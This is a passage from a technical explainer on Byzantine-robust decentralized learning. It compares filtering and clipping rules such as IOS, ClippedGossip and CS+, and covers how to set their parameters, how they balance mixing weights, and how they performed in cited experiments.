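- If the sender of Q is Byzantine, the new model must lie on the line between P and R.
- If the sender of R is Byzantine, the new model must lie on the line between P and Q.
- Only P lies on both lines, so the node cannot move.

The nodes at Q and R are stuck for the same reason, so the honest nodes never agree. Four nodes are therefore too few, and the formula requires five. Each extra parameter allows one more corner, which takes one more honest node. Replacing each node with a group of f nodes extends the argument to f attackers, so (d + 2)f nodes are never enough.

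A model with one parameter requires at least 3f + 1 nodes to tolerate f Byzantine nodes, which is the classical limit of fewer than a third Byzantine. A model with a million parameters would need at least 1,000,003 nodes to tolerate one Byzantine node. Gaucher and colleagues call this dependence on the number of parameters, d, prohibitive for machine learning.

The hull guarantee is also weak, because honest nodes would satisfy it even if they all adopted the model of the one node with the least typical data. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024) note in *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* that the early work on convex hulls sought agreement but not an optimal result. The r-robustness standard behind the spectral limit instead requires progress towards the original mean, and algorithms can meet it with any number of parameters.

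### What vector filters can promise

For large models, filters can promise an error in proportion to how much the honest models differ. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) lists such bounds for a central server. They have the form

‖output − honest mean‖² ≤ λ × (variance of the honest inputs),

where λ depends on the number of workers N and the number of honest workers H. The values are 6H/(2H − N) for Krum, 4H²/(2H − N)² for the geometric median and 6H(N − H)/(2H − N)² for the trimmed mean. No rule can have a λ below (N − H)/(2H − N).

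With 20 honest workers out of 25, λ is 8 for Krum, about 7.1 for the geometric median and about 2.7 for the trimmed mean, while the lower limit is about 0.33. If all 25 are honest, the trimmed mean discards nothing and its λ is 0, but λ is still 6 for Krum and 4 for the geometric median. These are upper bounds, and actual errors may be much smaller, but they show that Krum and the geometric median aren't guaranteed to recover the mean even when nobody attacks.

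Wu and colleagues prove a similar bound for IOS in a network without a server by considering two cases at each removal. If the remaining Byzantine models are, on average, far from the honest ones relative to the spread of the honest models, at least one of them is farther from the overall average than any honest neighbour's model, so IOS removes a Byzantine model. Otherwise, IOS may remove an honest model, but the remaining Byzantine models can do only limited damage.

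The proof requires that q be at least the number of Byzantine neighbours and that the q neighbours with the largest weights together hold a fraction w of the node's total weight, with w less than a third. The contraction constant c is then at most 12w/(1 − 3w), and the error is at most c times the distance between the honest weighted average and the honest model farthest from it.

### Two groups that never agree

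All these bounds weaken if honest models differ greatly, and filters can then prevent honest nodes from learning from one another. The simplest case is a deadlock between two groups of three honest nodes, which Wu and colleagues call the two-castle problem. Suppose the first group starts at z₁ = 0 with the loss x², and the second at z₂ = 10 with the loss (x − 10)². The best common value is 5, but a node in the first group takes the median of 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, and so stays at 0.

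The training step doesn't move the node either, because the gradient of x² at 0 is 0. Mixing the median with the node's own value doesn't help, since both are 0. Krum and the geometric median also return 0.

A filter that removes fewer messages can break the deadlock. IOS with q = 1 removes one of the two 10s, so a node in the first group moves to (0 + 0 + 0 + 10)/4 = 2.5. With q = 2 it removes both and the node stays at 0, but the IOS guarantee does not cover that setting because two of five equal weights are 40% of the total. The trimmed mean with q = 1 keeps one neighbour at 0 and one at 10, so the node moves to 3.33, while with q = 2 it removes all the neighbours.

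Wu and colleagues also trained a simple digit classifier on a larger two-castle network with 10 honest nodes. In one version all nodes had the same mix of digits, and in the other each node had images of only one digit. The accuracies without an attack were:

| Rule | Same mix of digits | One digit per node |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 91.71% | 91.73% |
| Geometric median | 91.67% | 89.29% |
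| Coordinate-wise median | 91.49% | 77.60% |
| Krum | 90.72% | 17.45% |
| Similarity-based reweighting | 76.42% | 10.34% |
| No communication | 90.24% | 10.00% |

Similarity-based reweighting gives each neighbour a weight based on how similar its model is to the node's own. When each node had training data for only one digit, this method did barely better than no communication.

The trimmed mean and IOS reached 91.72% and 91.73% in that version, within 0.01 points of plain averaging. This is weak evidence for either rule, because the correct q with no attackers is 0, and at that setting neither rule discards anything.

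Gaucher and colleagues identify a more general problem with applying a robust average directly to neighbours' models. In a sparse network, a node's neighbours may not be typical of the whole network, so even a perfect estimate of their mean can be far from the network-wide mean. Gaucher and colleagues instead filter the differences between the node's model and its neighbours' models, then move its model a limited distance in the resulting direction.

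### One link between two cliques

The problem is more severe if only one link connects two groups. He and colleagues tested this without attackers on a "dumbbell" network of two cliques with 10 nodes each. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and gave each clique half of the digits. With each of three robust rules (the geometric median, the trimmed mean and UBAR), the average model in the first clique got stuck at 50% accuracy during 900 rounds of training.

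A model scores 50% if it recognizes five digits perfectly and never gets the other five right. The node at the end of the link receives nine models from its own clique and one from the other. When the two cliques clearly differ on a parameter, the outside value is the largest or the smallest, so trimming one value from each end removes it. In UBAR, the outside model also does poorly on the loss test, because the node has no examples of the digits that model learned.

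The filters did well on accuracy when both cliques had the same mix of digits. Each clique could learn all ten digits from its own data, so its accuracy did not show whether the two cliques were still communicating.

In a second experiment, on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the failure was visible even though the data were evenly mixed. With the geometric median and the trimmed mean, the average model of each clique was more than 80% accurate, but the average of all 20 models was less than 30% accurate. The cliques had converged to different good solutions, and averaging their parameters produced a poor model. Testing only individual nodes or groups can therefore miss a complete breakdown of communication. With plain gossip averaging, the two cliques did not drift apart.

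He and colleagues then tried two remedies on the split digits. The first was bucketing, which Karimireddy and colleagues had proposed for training with a server. A node randomly groups the incoming models, in this case into pairs, and averages each group before applying the filter. If an outside value differs by 10 from otherwise identical values, pairing reduces the difference to 5, so the value stands out less. But pairing also mixes Byzantine messages with honest ones, so one Byzantine message in ten affects one pair in five, which doubles the share of bad inputs.

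With bucketing, the trimmed mean rose above 50% but still did worse than the clipping method of He et al. The geometric median gained only about one percentage point, and UBAR hardly changed.

The second remedy, an extra random link between the cliques, did not help the three filters on its own. Unless both links end at the same node, each linked node still receives only one model from outside its clique, so a filter can reject it as before. With both bucketing and the extra link, all three filters exceeded 50%.

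### How many messages to discard

If q is too small, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose B has two Byzantine neighbours instead of one, and both send 3,988. A trimmed mean with q = 1 removes only one of these values, along with A's 0, and averages the remaining 3, 4, 9 and 3,988 to get 1,001.

The medians don't use q, but they too fail once Byzantine models outnumber honest ones at a node. He and colleagues trained five honest nodes in a ring, all with the same mix of data, and attached two Byzantine nodes to each, so every honest node had three honest models, including its own, and two Byzantine ones. The trimmed mean and the geometric median could sometimes withstand the attack. When they attached one more Byzantine node to a single honest node, training failed throughout the network with both rules.

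If q is too large, a node throws away honest messages. B has four neighbours in the example, so a trimmed mean with q = 2 discards all their messages and leaves B with only its own model. Even when q is right, the trimmed mean discards at least as many honest messages as Byzantine ones, because it removes 2q values and only q can be Byzantine. IOS and nearest-neighbour averaging remove only q models, so they lose fewer honest messages when q is overestimated.

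The IOS guarantee also limits how large q can be. With Metropolis–Hastings weights, no neighbour of a node with ten links has a weight above 1/11. The node can safely set q to 3, since 3/11 is less than a third, but q = 4 may be too large, since 4/11 is more than a third. The bound on c worsens quickly well before q reaches this limit. For a node with 20 neighbours, each with weight 1/21, the bound is about 0.67 for q = 1, 1.6 for q = 2 and 5.3 for q = 4.

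The best setting is therefore the smallest q that covers the largest plausible number of Byzantine neighbours. This can differ from node to node, which IOS allows. A node with 20 neighbours may have to allow for more attackers than one with five. Discarding messages does the most harm at a node that provides one of the few links between two groups.

In the dumbbell, no setting of q solves the problem. With q = 0, the node at the end of the link has no protection if a neighbour is Byzantine. With q = 1, it discards the only message from the other clique if the two cliques' models differ enough.

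## Limiting how far each message can move a model

When one link joins two cliques, a filter tends to discard the only message from the other side. A projection shortens that message but keeps its direction, so some of the information still gets through. In the test where each clique had half of the digits, the clipping rule of He and colleagues was the only robust rule that learned as fast as plain gossip averaging. But shortened Byzantine messages also get through in every round, and how much harm they do depends mainly on the clipping radius τ.

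### The ClippedGossip update

He and colleagues call their rule ClippedGossip, and an earlier version of their paper called it self-centred clipping. After its gradient step, node i clips each neighbour's difference from its own model, zⱼ = xⱼ − xᵢ, and adds the weighted sum of the results to its own model:

xᵢ ← xᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ Clip(zⱼ, τᵢ), where Clip(z, τ) = min(1, τ/‖z‖) · z.

Here ‖z‖ is the length of the difference z. For example, if a neighbour's model differs from the node's by z = (3, 4), then ‖z‖ is 5. Scaling z down to a radius of 2 gives (1.2, 1.6).

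A neighbour with weight w can therefore move the node by at most wτ in one round, whatever the other neighbours send. The bound holds because the node measures every difference from its own model, the only one it can identify as honest. If it measured from the average of all messages, as IOS does, attackers could first shift that average towards their own messages.

The limit doesn't depend on an honest majority. In the ring experiment where a Byzantine majority at one node defeated the trimmed mean and the geometric median, ClippedGossip with a radius of 0.1 still succeeded. But all five honest nodes had the same mix of data, so a node that ignored its neighbours could also have learned well.

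### Small pulls add up

Suppose an attacker has weight 0.1 at a node and the radius is 2. The attacker can move the node by at most 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 in one round. But the node measures the next round's differences from its new position, so the attacker can then send a model 2 units from that position in the same direction. Over 100 rounds, the attacker can move the node by up to 20.

If only one node's model moves away from the others, its honest neighbours pull it back. But if every honest node has such an attacker as a neighbour and all the attackers push in the same direction, the honest models move together. The differences between them stay the same, so the honest nodes don't pull each other back, and the whole network ends up 20 units away. If only one of ten honest nodes has an attacker as a neighbour, the network-wide mean moves a tenth as far, provided that all nodes use the same radius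 and linked nodes give each other equal weights.

The total bias stays limited if the pulls shrink quickly enough. If the radius in the example fell by 10% each round, the attacker's largest pulls would be 0.2, 0.18, 0.162 and so on, which add up to 2 instead of 20. A radius that follows the differences between honest models can shrink like this as those models become more similar.

### Balancing two errors

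Ideally, a node would add up the unclipped differences from its honest neighbours and ignore the rest. With clipping at radius τ, Byzantine neighbours with total weight b can still shift the sum by at most bτ, and each honest difference longer than τ is cut to length τ. Increasing τ allows a larger Byzantine shift but removes less from the honest differences.

To find the best compromise, He and colleagues bound the honest loss by a simpler expression. If a difference is longer than τ, then ‖zⱼ‖/τ is greater than 1, so

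‖zⱼ‖ − τ < ‖zⱼ‖ < ‖zⱼ‖²/τ.

Shorter differences lose nothing. Let A be the weighted sum of squared honest differences, Σ wⱼ‖zⱼ‖² over the honest neighbours. The total honest loss is then at most A/τ, which gives

error ≤ bτ + A/τ.

The right-hand side is smallest at τ = √(A/b), where its derivative, b − A/τ², is zero. Both terms then equal √(Ab), so the error is at most 2√(Ab). This radius grows when honest models are farther apart and shrinks when attackers have more weight.

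In the earlier example, node B holds 3, and its neighbours are the attacker Z and honest nodes at 0, 9 and 4. With a weight of 0.2 on each of the five models, A = 0.2 × (9 + 36 + 1) = 9.2 and b = 0.2, so the radius is √(A/b) = √46, or about 6.8. The honest neighbours' models differ from B's by at most 6, so the limit does not change their messages. Z can move B by at most 0.2 × 6.8, or about 1.36. The bound of 2√(Ab) is twice that.

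The bound is loose because ‖zⱼ‖ − τ is never more than ‖zⱼ‖²/(4τ). With this sharper inequality, the best radius is half the one that He and colleagues derive, and the error is at most √(Ab).

### Why no node can compute this radius

The sum A covers only honest neighbours, and b is the weight that Byzantine neighbours actually hold. To compute √(A/b), a node would have to know which neighbours are honest, and then it could ignore the others. In *Byzantine-Robust Gossip*, Gaucher and colleagues therefore call this an oracle rule. They add that the formula averages over the random noise in the gradients, so a node would also need to know how noisy its neighbours' updates are.

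Including all neighbours in the sum doesn't solve the problem. If the Byzantine neighbours all send models at distance M, they add bM² to the sum, and the radius becomes √(A/b + M²). This is always greater than M, so their messages are not shortened, however large M is.

The convergence theorem of He and colleagues assumes the oracle radius, and one of their experiments uses it. Two honest nodes held 0, two held 200, and two attackers tried to keep the honest nodes from agreeing on their average, 100. ClippedGossip ended closer to 100 than the trimmed mean or the median did. But a real node could not have set its radius that way, so the result shows only how ClippedGossip performs with a well-chosen radius.

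### A radius based on the nearest neighbours

For practical use, He and colleagues propose a heuristic that treats the nearest models as if they were the honest ones:

1. The node sorts the models it has received by their distance from its own.
2. It keeps the nearest ones, up to a total weight of 1 − δmax. Honest models, including the node's own, always have at least this much weight.
3. It sets τ to the square root of the weighted sum of squared distances to the models it kept.

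Unlike the oracle formula, this one doesn't divide by the Byzantine weight, which makes the radius about a third as large when that weight is 0.1. According to He and colleagues, their adaptive radius is generally a bit smaller than the theoretical one, which limits the attackers' influence but slows convergence slightly. Gaucher and colleagues tested a version that does include the division, and they point out that no theory supports the heuristic.

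### The CS+ rule

Gaucher and colleagues propose a radius that a node can compute and that comes with a proof. They call the resulting rule CS+, where CS stands for "clipped sum". The node needs only the distances to its neighbours and an upper bound b on their Byzantine weight:

1. It sorts the differences from longest to shortest.
2. It adds up the neighbours' weights in that order until the total reaches 2b.
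3. It sets τ to the length of the difference at which this happens, and shortens all longer differences to τ.

With unit weights, τ is the 2b-th largest difference. If a node has ten neighbours and up to two may be Byzantine, it sets τ to the fourth-largest difference.

The proof depends on the factor of 2. Neighbours with a total weight of 2b are at distance τ or more, and at most b of that weight is Byzantine, so the honest neighbours among them have a total weight between b and 2b. After clipping, each of their differences has length τ. The weighted lengths of these differences therefore add up to at least bτ, which is the most the Byzantine neighbours can contribute.

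The Byzantine pull plus the honest loss is thus at most the total weighted length of these honest differences before clipping. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard bound on sums of products, then implies that the squared error is at most 2b · A. Gaucher and colleagues mention that Allouah and colleagues found the same threshold at about the same time in work on training with a central server.

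The table compares four ways to set the radius at node B. If B used only its honest neighbours' full differences, it would move to 3.8. For the nearest-neighbour heuristic, B's own weight counts towards the total in step 2.

| Radius | τ if Z sends 3,988 | τ if Z sends 8 | Lowest and highest result Z can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 and 3.6 |
| Oracle, √(A/b) | 6.8 | 6.8 | 2.4 and 5.2 |
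| Nearest-neighbour heuristic | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 and 3.8 |
| CS+ | 6 | 5 | 2.6 and 5 |

The fixed radius works well here because 2 happens to suit these values. If the honest models were 100 times as far apart, the other three radii could grow to match, but B would hardly move with a radius of 2.

An attacker can also make a computed radius too small. If Z sends B a copy of B's own model, the CS+ radius falls to 3 and the heuristic's radius to 1.4. The honest neighbour at 9 then has less influence on B, although Z has sent nothing suspicious.

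This matters most for a node that provides the only link between two cliques. Suppose all the models in its own clique are identical and the model it receives from the other clique is 10 away from them. With unit weights and b = 1, CS+ uses the second-largest difference, which is zero, so the node ignores the other clique just as a filter would. The heuristic also gives zero if δmax is the weight of one neighbour. During training, random gradients normally keep the models in a clique slightly apart, so some information can still cross the link. ClippedGossip succeeded on the split digits with a fixed radius of 1, in a test that He and colleagues ran without attackers.

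### Step sizes and late messages

Gaucher and colleagues multiply the clipped sum by a communication step size. With unit weights, a safe step size depends on the largest Laplacian eigenvalue, which a node cannot compute from local information. A step size of 1/2 is always safe with Metropolis–Hastings weights, which only require neighbours to exchange their link counts.

Nodes that use different radii may pull on each other unequally, which can move the network-wide mean even without attackers.

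A Byzantine node can also stay silent, which can stop its honest neighbours from updating if they wait for every message. Gaucher and colleagues show that a node can update once the missing messages have a total weight of at most b. The simplest version of their proof doubles the factor in the error bound, so CS+ needs 8b < μ2 instead of 4b < μ2.

### Why no fixed radius meets the definition

Gaucher and colleagues call a rule robust if its squared error is at most ρbA for every possible set of messages, where ρ is a constant. No rule with a fixed radius can meet this definition.

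If all honest neighbours hold the same model as the node, A is zero, so the error must be zero too. But with any fixed radius above zero, Byzantine neighbours can still move the node by bτ. In the example, if B's honest neighbours all held 3, Z could still move B by 0.4 per round with a radius of 2. With CS+, the radius would be zero and B would not move.

A radius fixed at zero passes this test but makes the node discard every neighbour's message. If honest neighbours with total weight h all differ from the node by the same amount, the squared error is hA, which exceeds ρbA when h is greater than ρb. No constant ρ therefore works for every number of neighbours. A fixed positive radius fails in the same way when honest models are very far apart, because clipping then removes nearly all of the difference.

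Even so, fixed radii can work well on a particular training task. He and colleagues compared radii of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 10 on two cliques of five honest nodes, each with one attacker. The attackers used wrong labels, reversed their updates, or sent models shifted slightly away from the honest average. Accuracy was similar for all five radii, and they concluded that it is not very sensitive to the choice of radius. The nearest-neighbour heuristic also did well.

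In *Byzantine-Robust Gossip*, Gaucher and colleagues call the clipping radius a very sensitive parameter and say it is unclear what happens when nodes clip too little. The comparison by He and colleagues covers a hundredfold range of radii, but it doesn't answer that question because it uses only handwritten digits and none of its three attacks was designed to exploit the weak link between the cliques.

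### Signs of a wrong radius

Whether a radius is too large or too small also depends on the learning rate. Suppose two honest nodes have the losses x² and (x − 10)², so the best common value is 5. The link between them has weight 0.25 and the radius is 2. An attacker linked to the first node, also with weight 0.25, always sends a value at least 2 above that node's own. The models eventually settle at these values:

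| Learning rate | Without the attacker | With the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 and 7.5 | 5.0 and 7.5 |
| 0.01 | 4.9 and 5.1 | 17.9 and 17.1 |

At the higher learning rate, the radius is too small. Each node's gradient step moves it further towards its own optimum than the other node's message can move it back, so the models stay apart. Plain averaging would bring them to about 4.2 and 5.8.

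At the lower learning rate, the honest nodes almost agree, but their gradient steps are too small to counteract the attacker, which pulls both models well outside the range from 0 to 10 spanned by their own optima. Lowering the learning rate during training may therefore require a smaller radius too.

When the radius is too large, the node rarely clips anything, and the models drift. Honest nodes may agree closely while their loss on honest data gets worse. A fixed radius can become too large during training because the differences between honest models usually shrink as they converge. Recording how the radius compares with the typical difference over time is therefore useful.

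When the radius is too small, the node clips most messages in every round, so its differences from its neighbours shrink very slowly. For example, suppose a node holds 0 and its neighbour, which has weight 0.25, stays at 200. Plain averaging moves the node by 50 in the first round. With a radius of 2, the node moves by only 0.5 per round and needs 200 rounds to reach 100.

A model that stays local does well on its own node's data but badly on kinds of data that only other nodes have. Test data should therefore include those kinds.

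A high share of clipped messages does not prove that the radius is bad. With CS+, for example, a node with ten neighbours and b = 2 normally shortens three differences every round, even without an attack.

### When b is wrong

For CS+, the proof holds as long as the true Byzantine weight is no greater than b. Beyond that, protection weakens before it disappears. Suppose a node has ten neighbours with unit weights and sets b to 2, so the radius is the fourth-largest difference. Attackers can raise the radius by sending very distant models, which take the top places in the ranking:

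| Actual attackers | Largest radius they can cause |
|---|---|
| 0 | fourth-largest honest difference |
| 1 | third-largest honest difference |
| 2 | second-largest honest difference |
| 3 | largest honest difference |
| 4 or more | no limit |

With three attackers, the error bound no longer applies, but each attacker still can't move the model further than the most distant honest neighbour can. With four attackers, the four largest differences can all be Byzantine, so the attackers can choose the radius and leave the node as exposed as it would be under plain averaging.

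The nearest-neighbour heuristic has less margin for error in δmax. If δmax is too low, the node can keep a distant Byzantine model, which can make the radius arbitrarily large. If B assumed it had no Byzantine neighbours, Z's message of 3,988 would raise the radius to about 1,782 and move B by about 356.

One practical advantage of a fixed radius is that it doesn't depend on b, so an unexpected attacker adds its own wτ to the possible movement in each round. This movement can still add up over many rounds.

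If b is too high, CS+ shortens more honest messages than necessary. With ten neighbours and b = 4, the radius is the eighth-largest difference. If four neighbours are Byzantine, they can all send the node copies of its own model. Only the six honest neighbours' differences can then be above zero, so the radius is zero and the node stops learning from anyone. To rule this out, a node needs at least 2b honest neighbours whose models differ from its own. With b = 5, the radius is the smallest of the ten differences, so a single attacker can reduce it to zero in the same way.

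Up to that point, overestimating b does less damage than with a filter that discards messages. When CS+ shortens the difference to a neighbour's model, it keeps the direction, so the node can still approach that model over several rounds.

### Penalties and signs

Some older methods limit each neighbour's pull by changing the training objective. He and colleagues discuss one such method, which Jie Peng and Qing Ling proposed in 2020. It adds a total-variation penalty, a cost that grows with the differences between neighbours' models. Node i tries to reduce

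fᵢ(xᵢ) + λ Σⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖₁,

where fᵢ is its own loss, λ sets the strength of the penalty and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences over all parameters. With learning rate η, its update is

xᵢ ← xᵢ − η(gᵢ + λ Σⱼ sign(xᵢ − xⱼ)).

The sign is +1 or −1 for each parameter, or 0 if the two values are equal. A neighbour can therefore move each parameter by at most ηλ per round, no matter how extreme its message is. Decentralized RSA, named after a 2019 method for training with a server, uses the same kind of sign-based update.

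Clipping is closely related to the sign-based method because it also follows the gradient of a penalty. Its penalty grows quadratically with the difference between two values up to the clipping threshold τ, and linearly beyond it. When the values are close, the clipped pull shrinks in proportion to their difference, whereas the sign-based pull stays at full strength until they are equal.

The limits also scale differently with model size. With a sign-based method, a neighbour can change all d parameters at once and so move the whole model by up to ηλ√d. For a million parameters, that is 1,000 times the limit for a single parameter. With clipping, a neighbour can move the whole model by at most wτ, regardless of the number of parameters.

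Choosing λ involves the same compromise as choosing τ. Suppose again that two honest nodes have losses x² and (x − 10)². At 5, their gradients are 10 and −10, so the penalty can hold them together there only if λ is at least 10. With λ = 4, they settle at 2 and 8. But with λ = 10, an attacker linked to one of them can also pull with a force of 10 and move their common value from 5 to 7.5.

He and colleagues note that Peng and Ling's method can handle data that differ between nodes, but that its guarantees cover only strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with a single minimum. Neural networks generally don't have such losses. He and colleagues add that even for strongly convex losses, the proven convergence rate is worse than that of ordinary SGD on a single machine.

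## Keeping every honest node's data equally weighted

A defence can contain the attackers and still train the wrong model, if it gives some honest nodes' data more influence than others'.

### The honest average behind a rule

If a node knew which of its neighbours were honest, it could take a weighted average of their models and its own. A robust rule has to approximate such an average without this information. Wu and colleagues put the weights of these honest-only averages in a virtual mixing matrix W, with one row and one column for each honest node. The matrix is used only in the analysis, since no node can compute it. Each row sums to one, but a column may sum to more or less than one.

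As in the guarantee for IOS, a rule's output may differ from this average by at most c times the distance from the average to the farthest honest model that the node holds or receives. If c is zero, training proceeds as if the attackers were absent and the honest nodes averaged with the weights in W.

Ye, Zhu and Ling (2023) use the same definition in *On the Tradeoff between Privacy Preservation and Byzantine-Robustness in Decentralized Learning* and point out that several pairs of W and c can fit the same rule. They leave open how to find the best pair.

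### A weighted objective instead of the average

Take the line A–B–C without attackers, and suppose the nodes' data are the single numbers 0, 7 and 0. Each node's loss is half the squared distance between its model and its own number, so the average loss is smallest at the mean, 7/3. If every node gives equal weight to itself and each neighbour, the mixing matrix is:

| | weight on A | weight on B | weight on C |
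|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **B** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **C** | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Column sum | 5/6 | 4/3 | 5/6 |

Averaging with these weights changes the plain mean of the models, but not the mean weighted by each node's long-run influence:

y = (2/7)x_A + (3/7)x_B + (2/7)x_C.

Only the gradient steps can move y. With learning rate η, each step takes a node the fraction η of the way towards its own number, so

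y ← (1 − η)y + η(2/7 · 0 + 3/7 · 7 + 2/7 · 0) = (1 − η)y + 3η.

This converges to 3. If the learning rate shrinks suitably, all three nodes agree on 3, and further training does not bring them closer to 7/3, because they minimize a weighted loss in which B counts for 3/7 instead of 1/3. With Metropolis–Hastings weights, the columns sum to one, so each node counts for a third and the nodes reach the correct 7/3.

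Wu and colleagues measure the imbalance by the average squared difference between the column sums and one, which they call χ². Here it is

χ² = (1/3) · [(1/6)² + (1/3)² + (1/6)²] = 1/18.

The imbalance is much larger in a network with a hub. If ten nodes each link only to the same central node, equal weighting gives the central node's data 35% (11/31) of the total influence instead of 9% (1/11), and χ² is about 1.67.

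Unequal weighting would matter little if all nodes drew their data from the same source, because every weighted average of their losses would have nearly the same minimum. But if the central node were a large hospital with unusual patients, the model would fit those patients better and the other nodes' patients worse.

When there are no attackers, nodes can correct the imbalance with methods such as push-sum, in which they exchange extra quantities alongside their models. Wu and colleagues advise against this when there are attackers, because the extra messages also need protection.

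### The three-part error bound

Wu and colleagues prove a bound on the long-run error of any rule that fits the definition. They measure the error by the squared gradient of the honest nodes' average loss, evaluated at the average of their models. It is zero at a minimum. Up to a constant factor, its average over a long training run is at most

(c²|H| + χ²) · (σ² + ζ²max + σ²D/|H|).

Here |H| is the number of honest nodes and σ² is the sampling noise in their gradients. The heterogeneity ζ² bounds the squared distance between honest gradients and the mean, averaged over nodes, while the stricter ζ²max bounds that distance for every honest node. D is the disagreement between honest models, summed over all rounds.

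The estimation error, c²|H|, comes from Byzantine messages and the rule's inaccuracy. The mixing error, χ², comes from unequal column sums. The consensus error, D, affects the bound only in proportion to the other two. If c and χ² are both zero, the bound is zero, however much the data differ. Training with a central server also has an estimation error, but the mixing and consensus errors arise only in decentralized networks.

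The bound is useful only if D stays finite. Wu and colleagues prove that it does if

c < λ/(8√|H|),

where λ is the smallest fraction of the squared disagreement that one round of averaging with W removes. In a fully connected network with equal weights, λ is 1, so with ten honest nodes c must be below about 0.04.

This condition is strict. For a single attacker in a fully connected network, the proven bound on c for IOS falls below the threshold only with more than about 9,200 honest nodes. Yet IOS worked well in the paper's experiments with ten honest nodes and two attackers. The theorem therefore helps identify what makes a rule good but is of little use for deciding how many attackers a small network can tolerate.

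The same two properties of a rule also matter when nodes protect their privacy. Ye and colleagues study nodes that add random noise to their models so that neighbours cannot reconstruct their data. The noise increases the error from defending against attackers, and Ye and colleagues recommend rules with better mixing to limit the increase.

*Generalization Error Matters in Decentralized Learning Under Byzantine Attacks* (2024) studies how well the trained model performs on new data. Its proof compares two training runs whose data differ in one sample at one honest node, and tracks the average distance between the honest models in the two runs. Mixing with W cannot increase that average if the columns of W sum to one. Otherwise, a node with a large column sum can contribute more than its share of the difference, and the proof requires a different method.

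### Which rules meet both requirements

A good rule thus has a small c and a virtual matrix whose columns sum to one. Wu and colleagues derived c for eight rules in a fully connected network where a share φ of the n nodes is Byzantine, and checked the column sums in networks with missing links. FABA, an older filter for training with a server, removes the models farthest from the average, as IOS does, but without using mixing weights. He and colleagues adapted centred clipping, another server-based rule, into self-centred clipping, or ClippedGossip.

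| Rule | c, up to a constant factor | Can c be small enough? | Do the columns always sum to one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 1 + φ | no | no |
| Geometric median | (1 − φ)/(1 − 2φ) | no | no |
| Krum | n − q | no | no |
| Trimmed mean | φ(1 − φ)/(1 − 2φ)² | yes | no |
| FABA | φ/(1 − 3φ) | yes | no |
| Centred clipping | φ | yes | no |
| Self-centred clipping | φ | yes | yes |
| IOS | φ/(1 − 3φ) | yes | yes |

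For the medians and Krum, c stays above 1 even with no attackers. This matches their failure in the two-castle problem, where two honest groups never agree. For the other rules, c shrinks to zero as the share of attackers does.

Self-centred clipping has the smallest c of the rules that meet both requirements, but only if its radius is well chosen. IOS instead needs the number of Byzantine neighbours, which Wu and colleagues consider easier to estimate than a good radius.

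A later paper, *Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Learning with Data Heterogeneity* (2025), seems to contradict the last column. It says that only the rows of the virtual matrices for the trimmed mean, IOS and self-centred clipping are guaranteed to sum to one. This is probably because it treats these rules as one class, and the common definition sets no condition on the columns. The result for IOS also requires the same limits on q as the IOS error bound.

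### How IOS balances the columns

IOS starts from doubly stochastic weights for the whole network, including the Byzantine nodes. To obtain the virtual matrix, Wu and colleagues delete the Byzantine nodes and add the weight each honest node had given them to that node's weight on itself. Weights between honest nodes don't change. Since two honest neighbours give each other the same weight, the matrix remains symmetric and its columns sum to one.

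This happens only in the analysis. The actual update divides the remaining weights by their sum, which spreads the discarded weight over all the models that the node keeps. The difference shows up on the line A–B–C with the attacker Z beside B. The models are 0, 3 and 9, and each link has weight 1/4. If Z sends 3,988, B discards it:

| | New value of A | New value of B | New value of C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
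| Virtual matrix | 0.75 | 3.75 | 7.5 | 4 |
| Actual IOS update | 0.75 | 4 | 7.5 | 4.08 |

B's actual value is the equal average of 0, 3 and 9. In the virtual average, B's own model has weight 1/2 and the other two have weight 1/4 each. The honest mean therefore moves from 4 to 4.08, even though B removed the only Byzantine message. If Z repeats the attack in every round, B's data end up with 3/11 of the influence, while A's and C's data end up with 4/11 each.

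The virtual matrix is still balanced. The gap of 0.25 at B counts towards c, so the bound treats it as estimation error rather than mixing error. Describing the same updates with the weights that B actually uses would make the gap zero and χ² equal to 1/72. The rule can therefore change the honest mean even when the virtual matrix has balanced columns.

B could avoid the shift in this example by giving Z's weight to its own model. But filters sometimes discard honest messages too, and B may discard A's message while A keeps B's. B then still influences A without being influenced in return.

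The weights stay balanced if both ends of a link drop it together and each adds the link's weight to the weight it gives its own value. *Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout* (Dezhboro, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle by dropping suspicious links at random, with one shared random draw per link. When each node runs its own filter separately, nothing ensures that both ends drop the same link.

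Wu and colleagues also warn that Byzantine nodes can lie about how many links they have, a number their neighbours use to set the weights. They suggest first running an algorithm that maps the network reliably despite such lies. With Metropolis–Hastings weights, however, a false count changes only the weights on the liar's own links and the weights its neighbours give themselves. The weight between two honest nodes depends on their own counts, so the honest part of the matrix stays symmetric.

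### What the imbalance costs in practice

To measure the effect, Wu and colleagues trained a simple digit classifier on what they call an octopus graph, with ten honest nodes and two attackers. Each node had images of only one digit. They compared FABA with IOS, and centred clipping with self-centred clipping, because the methods in each pair differ mainly in whether the columns sum to one. In the sign-flipping attack, each Byzantine node sends its target the negative of the average honest model in the target's neighbourhood.

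| Rule | Columns sum to one | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under sign-flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| FABA | no | 89.26% | 89.26% |
| IOS | yes | 90.19% | 90.21% |
| Centred clipping | no | 89.26% | 32.20% |
| Self-centred clipping | yes | 90.19% | 32.24% |

Without an attack, the two unbalanced rules reached identical accuracy, and so did the two balanced ones. This suggests that the weights caused the gap of 0.93 percentage points between the pairs. IOS also beat FABA under all five attacks tested, by 0.6 to 1.0 points.

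A second network, the two-castle graph with ten honest nodes, served as a control. Equal weighting already gives balanced columns there, so FABA and IOS are the same rule. Both reached 91.66% accuracy under sign-flipping.

The unbalanced rules also brought the honest models closer together, but those models were slightly worse. Without an attack, the disagreement among honest models was about 0.000004 with the unbalanced rules, compared with 0.00002 with the balanced rules.

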